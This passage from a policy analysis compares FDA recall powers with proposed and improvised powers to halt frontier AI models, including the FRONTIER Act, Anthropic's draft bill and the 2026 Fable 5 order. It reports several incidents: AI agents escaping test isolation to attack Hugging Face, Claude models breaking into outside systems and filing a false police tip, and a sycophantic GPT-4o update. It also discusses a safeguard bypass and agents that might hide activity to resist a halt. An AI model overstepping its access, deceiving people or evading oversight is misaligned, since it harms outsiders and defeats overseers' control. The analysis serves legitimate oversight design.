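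The single-incident rule excludes harms that build up case by case, such as the deaths phenformin caused. Section 8 would therefore not cover a chatbot that occasionally encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves, however many people it affected in total.

The power would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build equally dangerous models below the threshold, and the Secretary could not use Section 8 against them. Anthropic (2026) recognized this problem in its own policy framework, which starts at 10^25 operations, and suggested that governments might later need a threshold based on capabilities.

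#### From the provisional order to court

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination and without a finished technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger was too imminent to wait, the Secretary could skip these steps but would have to explain why in writing.

The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The table shows the longest each step could take, with the order arriving on day 0.

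| Step | Latest day |
|---|---|
| Developer applies for an expedited hearing | 10 |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 40 |
| Provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it | 45 |
| Final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it | 135 |

A developer could shorten the first stage by applying sooner, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary decides on the application. If the developer applied on day 1, the Secretary would have to decide by day 31 and issue any final order by day 38.

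A final order would need a full written finding. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, who would presumably have the technical staff. The Secretary could overrule the Under Secretary's advice. Each renewal would last at most 90 days and require a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would also have to end an order once the danger had passed. A suspension of a drug's approval has no such time limits.

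At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer, so the developer would get its first independent review in court.

No court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the law was unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore halt a model for 45 days, let the provisional order lapse, and not have to defend the evidence to a judge. The main protection against abuse is that the Secretary could not issue another provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts.

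The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the order would stay in force unless the judge paused it. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, the same deferential test that the phenformin order survived.

#### What would have to stop

The Secretary could suspend a model's development, its release to others or the developer's own use of it. A narrower order could cut off certain customers or uses, or block access only until the developer added a particular safeguard.

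Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model, and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would prevent a developer from making small changes to a suspended model and releasing it under another name.

The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted with them. It would apparently not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the model's open weights and ran them independently.

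Each violation would carry a fine of up to $10 million, and every day would count as a separate violation. The fine's effect would depend on the developer's size. The bill places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. For a company just above that line, the maximum fine for one violation would be about twice its daily revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same fine would be about 7 percent of daily revenue. Executives might worry more about the criminal penalty, which is up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an order or directs others to do so.

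#### Who would tell the Secretary?

The largest developers would have to hire licensed independent evaluators with access to their models and records. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, so a warning would not depend on an outside group's petition, as it did with phenformin. Smaller developers would not need an evaluator but would still have to report critical safety incidents.

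Section 8 would be the only way for any other federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this restriction targets. The three restricted areas do not include a power to halt models, so a state might still be able to create one.

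### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called on governments in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* to give themselves legal authority to block dangerous deployments. It then circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. The draft uses the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 people or $1 billion, but also requires the danger to be imminent. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft covers fewer causes than the Act does, namely a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

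The main difference between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft is who decides to stop a model. Under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce decides, and the developer may sue afterward. Under the draft, the Commerce Department must first persuade a federal judge, much as the FDA must when the maker of an ordinary drug refuses a recall.

The judge would also treat the evidence differently. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. In a dispute like the one over phenformin, a judge would have to decide which experts were right, rather than whether the government's view was reasonable.

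The court would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider it anyway, since the department would have to show that harm to prove a catastrophic risk, but developers could argue from the wording that only the harm done by an order counts.

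Anthropic's draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. According to Hashim, the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would not. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency and to guard the power against abuse, but said the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". He promised clearer language on preemption, the overriding of state law, so that states would keep a role in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He was also open to reconsidering the risk thresholds, and he offered to keep discussing the burden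 of proof without committing to change it.

Cimino compared the proposal to emergency powers in workplace safety law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He also noted that under the workplace law a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. Requiring a judge's approval therefore does not have to mean a long wait. The speed of Anthropic's version would depend on how much proof the judge needed at the start.

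### Other federal proposals and orders

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded by seeking new language on containing models and a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Section 8 already covers autonomous cyberattacks, but the Secretary would still have to find a risk of harm above the bill's thresholds.

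Other lawmakers cited the same attack when they introduced a bipartisan bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) calls it the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would apply to systems that the department considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A test based on capability could be much easier to meet than one based on imminent risk, because a model may be able to cause such harm without being likely to do it soon.

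In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune worked on a separate bill, which Semafor reported was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a plan to let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, though the senators had not yet released the text. They were also considering a "duty of care", under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Unnamed sources told Punchbowl that the negotiations later stalled, partly because Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, according to the market news service Newsquawk.

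House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like the drug recall bill, each will lapse if it does not become law by the end of this Congress.

The federal government has already tried to cut off one developer by other means. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, the administration labeled the company a supply chain risk and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology. On March 26 a federal judge blocked both measures as likely unlawful, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier. The directive covered only the government's own use, so the public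 could still use Claude. The directive may explain why Anthropic wants a judge to decide first.

Mowshowitz also writes that the government has in practice already halted a model, Anthropic's Fable 5, and that the improvised way it did so damaged relations with allies. He cites this as a reason to create a formal procedure that a developer could quickly challenge in court.

### The powers compared

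The table covers the powers with known terms. The two federal entries are proposals.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Hearing before the stop? | What must stop | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law, as Italy applied it | Unlawful processing of personal data | National data protection authority | No, in urgent cases | Processing of users' data in that country | Yes: ChatGPT (2023, four weeks) and DeepSeek (2025) |
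| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate"; a serious, substantiated concern for measures to reduce systemic risk | European Commission | Usually a chance to respond; afterwards if urgent | Availability of a general-purpose model on the market | No known use; available since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A system presents a risk and breaks the act | National market surveillance authority | Usually a chance to respond; afterwards if urgent | Sale or use of an AI system | No known use; available since August 2026 |
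| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No halt power | Nobody | Not applicable | Nothing; developers must disclose and report, and in Illinois undergo audits from 2028 | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, unless the danger is too close | Development, release or internal use, in whole or part | Not law |
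| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | Imminent risk above the same thresholds, from a bioweapon, cyberattack or loss of control | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The department must first go to court | Release or use of a model | Not law |

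## What the FDA record implies for AI halt powers

No government is publicly known to have used a dedicated AI halt power, so nobody knows how one would work in practice. The FDA's record supports two predictions. One is that developers would give in to the threat of a halt, so officials would rarely need the power. The other is that officials would hesitate to use it even when a system was dangerous. A makeshift American halt in June 2026 offers some evidence on both.

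### The order against Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations, for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version of what followed. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

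On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government did not publish the order's legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on export control law, which it had never before enforced against access to an AI model.

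On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Fable 5 returned on July 1, after a 19-day halt.

The government also asked OpenAI that month to delay the release of its GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI complied under protest, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*, a law article on halting AI systems.

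### Would the threat be enough?

The hopeful argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The FDA rarely uses its powers because the threat of them is enough.
2. AI developers face pressures similar to those on food, drug and device companies.
3. Therefore an AI halt power would work while staying mostly unused.

The claim that the FDA's recall power works merely by existing is about half right. Kasel and USPlabs gave in quickly once officials had assembled their evidence and formally offered them the chance to recall their products voluntarily, but informal requests could drag on for months. A government that relied on the mere existence of its AI halt power would be copying the FDA's informal requests, the less successful part of its practice.

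AI developers, like drug companies, have reputations to protect and reasons to stay on good terms with the government. OpenAI's delay looks much like a drug company agreeing to an FDA request. But a drug company needs the agency's approval for its next product, and no American AI developer needs approval to release a model. The government's leverage over OpenAI rested on voluntary testing agreements.

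A halt can also cost a developer far more than a typical recall costs a food company. Take a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. Suppose the halted model brings in 30 percent of that, and half of the model's customers switch to the developer's older models in the meantime:

- Cost of a 19-day halt: 137 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 19 = about $390 million

The two shares are invented. The total is less than 1 percent of the developer's annual revenue, so the company would survive, but if it thinks the government is wrong, it has a good reason to argue before complying. It may worry even more about permanently losing customers to a rival.

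In June 2026, one developer complied with a request and the other, Anthropic, refused, according to the government. Two cases are too few to show how often developers would comply with requests. But when the government issued an order, Anthropic obeyed it the same evening, while disputing the reasons for it. A believable order would probably be enough to make an American company that runs its own models comply. It might not be enough for a foreign company, since DeepSeek answered Italian regulators by denying that European law applied to it.

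### Would the power be too hard to use?

The opposite argument starts from the same record:

1. The FDA rarely uses its powers because they take too much evidence, time and political courage.
2. Officials would face the same obstacles with AI.
3. Therefore AI laws need automatic triggers or lower thresholds.

The FDA's slow food recalls support the first premise, but its quick suspension of the Ixchiq vaccine's license is a counterexample. How hard it is to use a halt power depends a good deal on who holds it and what they have to prove.

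Perez offers some evidence that AI halts are rare too. In his study, two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. Nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, though sometimes a stop had been possible in principle. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, usually nobody had clear legal authority to stop the system. With vehicles, robots and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, the technical means were usually missing. A new halt power would therefore help with only some of these cases. Many were also small harms that no emergency law would cover. The database contains only harms that somebody reported.

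When governments have tried to halt an AI service, they have moved quickly. Italy restricted DeepSeek two days after sending it questions, and the Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release. Neither had to prove that the system would probably cause serious harm. A safety law that required such proof could take longer to use, but so far the complaint about AI halts is that they were too hasty, not too slow as with phenformin and nSpired.

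Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would need more support. Lower thresholds wouldn't solve the FDA's problem, because Congress had already set a fairly low one for food, and some FDA staff still wanted much stronger evidence. Officials who fear losing in court or being criticized in the press may demand more proof than the statute requires.

Automatic triggers are more promising for small stops that cause little disruption, because they can act faster than any official could convene a hearing. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026).

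The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 test runs is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 95 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones. In 100,000 runs:

- Dangerous runs stopped: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Safe runs stopped: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
- Share of stops that were justified: 95 ÷ (95 + 999) = about 9 percent

It is worth pausing ten harmless test runs to catch one dangerous run, but a trigger that cuts off hundreds of millions of customers ten times for every real emergency would be too disruptive. Developers and officials would soon look for ways to disable it.

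### The debate about an "FDA for AI"

Most writers who compare AI regulation with the FDA focus on approval before release, not on recalls or suspensions. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order requiring advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared it to drug review. The White House later softened the idea, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that opposes pre-approval.

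Supporters of approval tend to distrust remedies that come after the harm. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute values premarket review because it makes the manufacturer prove that a product is safe. The institute argues that ordinary enforcement leaves the hardest work to under-resourced bodies and often comes too late to repair the damage. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) argues that the United States should vet its most powerful AI models, as it already does cars, medicines and nuclear technology. *Certified Safe* (2024) also recommends that the government seriously consider approval, but only after it has built the capacity to do it well.

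The FDA's record gives supporters of premarket review for AI a good argument that they seldom make. Premarket review also helps in later emergencies, because the agency already has the company's data and an approval it can suspend. A government that first examines an AI model during a crisis has no earlier data from the developer and no approval to suspend.

Critics doubt that an FDA for AI would do more good than harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that paperwork favors large companies, and that requiring approval for tools that generate speech looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint. Yet it supports "rapid response to concrete threats", which is roughly what a well-designed halt power would provide. Someone could reject an FDA for AI and still consistently support the equivalent of a suspension power, though an order to switch off a chatbot would also raise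 free speech questions.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of ways to govern AI, rates the FDA's capacity to correct mistakes with AI-enabled medical devices as strong, partly because the agency can order recalls. That rating is generous, because the agency last ordered a device recall in 1992. In practice, its strength comes from the thousands of recalls that companies carry out themselves. Those recalls depend on the companies' own reports, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

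The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) is more cautious about the comparison. He lists several ways in which drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly: the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the harms, and the risks may spread from one system or user to others. Most of these problems also affect halt powers.

### How AI models differ from drugs and food

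#### Hosted models and open weights

A hosted model runs on servers and reaches users over the internet, so ending permission to offer it also takes it out of use, whereas bottles of a drug must be retrieved separately. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on countries that depend on foreign AI, concludes from the Fable 5 order that a government can withdraw such a model at any time and without notice. Turning it back on is also easy. The FDA usually stops sales first and leaves the more expensive retrieval until after a hearing, but that sequence makes little sense for a hosted model because there is nothing to do beyond stopping the service.

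Halting a model is harder when its weights are open. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on controlling frontier AI, notes that the comparison with recalls breaks down "at weights that cannot be recalled". An order could make the developer take down its own copies and stop releasing new ones, but it could not retrieve copies that others had downloaded. The nearest FDA example is the Philips breathing machines, most of which were in people's homes, where a device recall order does not apply. But Philips could send patients safer machines, and the old ones would eventually wear out. Copied files do not wear out, and people who downloaded a model to misuse it will not exchange it for a safer one.

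So for open weights, the useful time to decide is before release. This is the strongest argument for requiring some form of approval, at least for the most capable models. But under an approval system, officials would be blocking a model based on a forecast of harm, and much of the burden would fall on researchers and small companies that rely on open models.

#### Models used only by their developer

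An AI model that its developer hasn't released can still hurt people if it has access to the internet, whereas goods that never leave a company's warehouse rarely do. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and 700 of them joined the attack.

A public warning, the FDA's favorite informal tool, is of little use against an internal model, which has no customers to warn. Outsiders also see less of what an internal model does. The FDA receives millions of reports a year about devices, but the victim of an internal model may not even know that an AI was involved. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that Claude models had broken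 into the systems of three organizations (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)). Fortune reported that none of the three had noticed.

An AI agent may also resist the halt by hiding its activity or tampering with evidence. Perez points out that the law has always dealt with people who resist a halt, but lawmakers could assume that the machine would not.

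#### Harm without a monthly rate

Califano could estimate that phenformin was killing between 4 and 60 people a month. Officials might eventually be able to make a similar estimate for some AI harms, such as suicides linked to a chatbot, but not for a first catastrophe.

A model with a 1 percent chance per year of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people would have an expected toll of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year, about twice the low estimate of 48 for phenformin. Yet the danger would not meet the FDA's test for recalling a device, because serious harm is far from "more likely than not". A law that copied that wording would not cover the rare disasters that most worry its supporters.

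But nobody can measure that 1 percent, so an official who wanted to halt the model could say 5 percent and its developer could say 0.01 percent. The FDA acted against Sporicidin, the hospital disinfectant, because it had failed effectiveness tests, before anyone knew of an infection. Tests of what a model can do, and of how easily someone can defeat its safeguards, could similarly help justify halting it without a death count.

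But the Fable 5 dispute shows how hard such a test can be to interpret. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including a competitor's, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code in question. Sacks, by contrast, described the bypass as enabling a cyber weapon. Anthropic had a commercial interest in its findings, but if its tests were sound, halting Fable 5 removed very little danger, since an attacker could have used another model. The corresponding comparison clearly supported halting phenformin, which had a death rate at least five times that of other common drugs.

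#### Harm from the halt itself

Phenformin had several hundred thousand users, and Califano gave them up to 90 days to change treatment. Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic, and they got no notice. In an Indian opinion piece, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, Kohli (2026) complained that a model businesses had built their work on vanished overnight. The halt also took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to find and fix security flaws, which may have helped attackers a little.

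Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the disruption for most people. Most phenformin patients also had other treatments, but they needed medical care to switch. Someone who loses access to a chatbot can often open another in a minute, while a hospital or bank that has built software around a particular model may need weeks of testing to replace it. A grace period would help those users and is reasonable when the danger is steady and modest, but it is a poor choice when an attack might happen tomorrow.

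### What developers have halted voluntarily

Developers have also halted AI systems without an order. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

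Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers warned that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the model had scored well in formal evaluations, and a small group of users had liked it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

Anthropic took much longer to notice its problem. It had assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On July 18, 2026, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October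 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions and said it had turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

| | GPT-4o update | Claude's internet access in evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the problem | April 24, 2025 | July 18, 2026 (the false tip) |
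| Who found it | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | Anthropic, in an internal review |
| Time to find it | About 3 days | 72 days |
| From discovery to halt | 1 day to begin, about 1 more to finish | At most 11 days |
| What stopped | One version of the model | Live internet access during internal tests |
| Condition for resuming | None; the old version replaced it | Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior |

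Both companies acted fairly quickly once they knew. The large difference was in detection, which is consistent with one product being public and the other internal. Hundreds of millions of people were using GPT-4o and could complain, while the only outsiders who saw the false tip had no reason to suspect an AI.

These halts are weak evidence that developers would also stop when doing so would hurt their business. OpenAI had an earlier version ready to replace the update, and Anthropic's customers could keep using Claude. By September 2026 both companies had paused some training or releases, but neither was stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). When the government asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a flagship model that the company considered safe, the company reportedly refused.

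### Choices for an AI halt law

#### Who decides, and on what proof

A center director suspended Ixchiq's license within about a week, far faster than a Secretary acted on phenformin. An AI law could let the head of a technical agency halt a model for, say, two weeks, and leave longer halts to a cabinet secretary or a judge. But a lower-ranking official can be just as political and is harder for voters to hold responsible. A short time limit reduces the damage from a bad decision, though a developer could still permanently lose some customers during two weeks offline.

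The law could require more proof the longer a halt lasts. Investigators learn more once they have the developer's records, so it is fair to require less proof on the first day than on the fifteenth. Failed tests should be enough to start a halt, as they were with Sporicidin.

Anthropic objected that the standard behind the Fable 5 order would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can prevent every bypass. A rule requiring officials to compare a model with those already available would meet that objection. But if the rule lets each model be slightly more dangerous than the last, risk can build up to a level that nobody would have accepted at the start. The rule would therefore also need a fixed upper limit on risk.

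#### Hearings and deadlines

Under food law, the stop comes first and a hearing follows within two days. This sequence suits hosted models well because they can do harm quickly, and a developer that wins its hearing can restore service the same day. Customers who switched to a competitor in the meantime might never return, a risk device makers also face. A hearing within days would keep those losses small, though it would not prevent them entirely.

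Deadlines matter most before the first order. The FDA has none at that stage, as the delays over nSpired and Raw Farm showed. An AI law could require officials to halt a model, or explain in writing why not, within a fixed time after a qualified evaluator reports a serious danger. EU law does only part of this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it expressly tasks authorities with responding to serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but leaves action on general-purpose models to the Commission's discretion.

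A deadline can backfire if officials don't have the evidence in time. They might issue an order that a court overturns, or record a refusal to halt the model that the developer later cites against them. Allowing one short extension would help, as long as the developer must restrict the model in the meantime.

The law also needs a rule for ending a halt. Perez examined 40 AI governance laws, policies and other instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained when operation may resume. Anthropic had to negotiate Fable 5's return. Its own condition for restoring internet access in tests is clearer, but the company itself decides whether it has met that condition.

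#### Partial halts and the withdrawal plan

Califano kept phenformin available for the few patients who needed it, and the FDA let Elevidys shipments resume for patients who could walk. The Fable 5 order was also meant to be partial, but it became total because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans.

A partial halt will only be possible in an emergency if companies have already built the means to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require them to build the capacity to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Some users would still get around a partial halt. Pharmacists can enforce limits on a drug by refusing to fill prescriptions, but a blocked AI user may borrow someone else's account. For the most serious dangers, a complete stop may be the only safe option.

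Philips kept control of its own recall for years while many patients didn't know about the danger. An AI agency should be able to decide who must receive a warning, which records the developer must preserve, and whether cloud companies that also offer the model must stop. It should probably leave engineering decisions to the developer. OpenAI spread its rollback over about a day to keep ChatGPT stable, and an official who demanded a faster rollback might have caused an outage.

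#### Staff and access to evidence

A halt power depends on someone noticing the danger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI models, has a budget of $15 million, less than a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in every three hours. Sexton considers that budget too small for systematic work.

The FDA's slow hazard evaluations suggest that Congress should pay for the testing staff before it expects quick orders. But even a funded staff would not have found the false tip in Philadelphia without Anthropic's own records, which held the evidence, so evaluators would also need standing access to logs from internal use. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the center who now works at the AI oversight lab Transluce, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by calling for independent verification.

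Developers are right to worry that each outsider with access could leak a trade secret or help someone steal a model's weights. Evaluators could work on the developer's premises, but they might then come to depend on its goodwill. Small companies would also find constant inspection harder to afford, so it makes sense to limit it to developers of the most capable models.

#### Political misuse

The FDA's recent cases raise suspicions both that officials spared Raw Farm as a favor and that they might act against mifepristone regardless of the evidence.

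The Fable 5 order raised suspicions of political punishment. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, predicts that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies out of political favor. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, but outsiders could not rule it out without published reasons.

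A law could require officials to give written reasons for a halt order, treat equally dangerous models equally, and defend the order in court within days. Publishing every detail would sometimes teach attackers how to repeat a bypass of a model's safeguards, so a judge might have to read part of the evidence in private. Equal treatment could delay the first order if officials had to test every rival model beforehand, so the law could let them act against one model immediately and give them a few weeks to examine the others.

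Court review can't address favoritism that takes the form of inaction, because there is no order to challenge. This is another reason to require officials to explain in writing when they refuse to issue one. Under such a rule, the FDA would have had to explain in March 2026 why it wasn't ordering Raw Farm to recall its cheese while children were falling ill.
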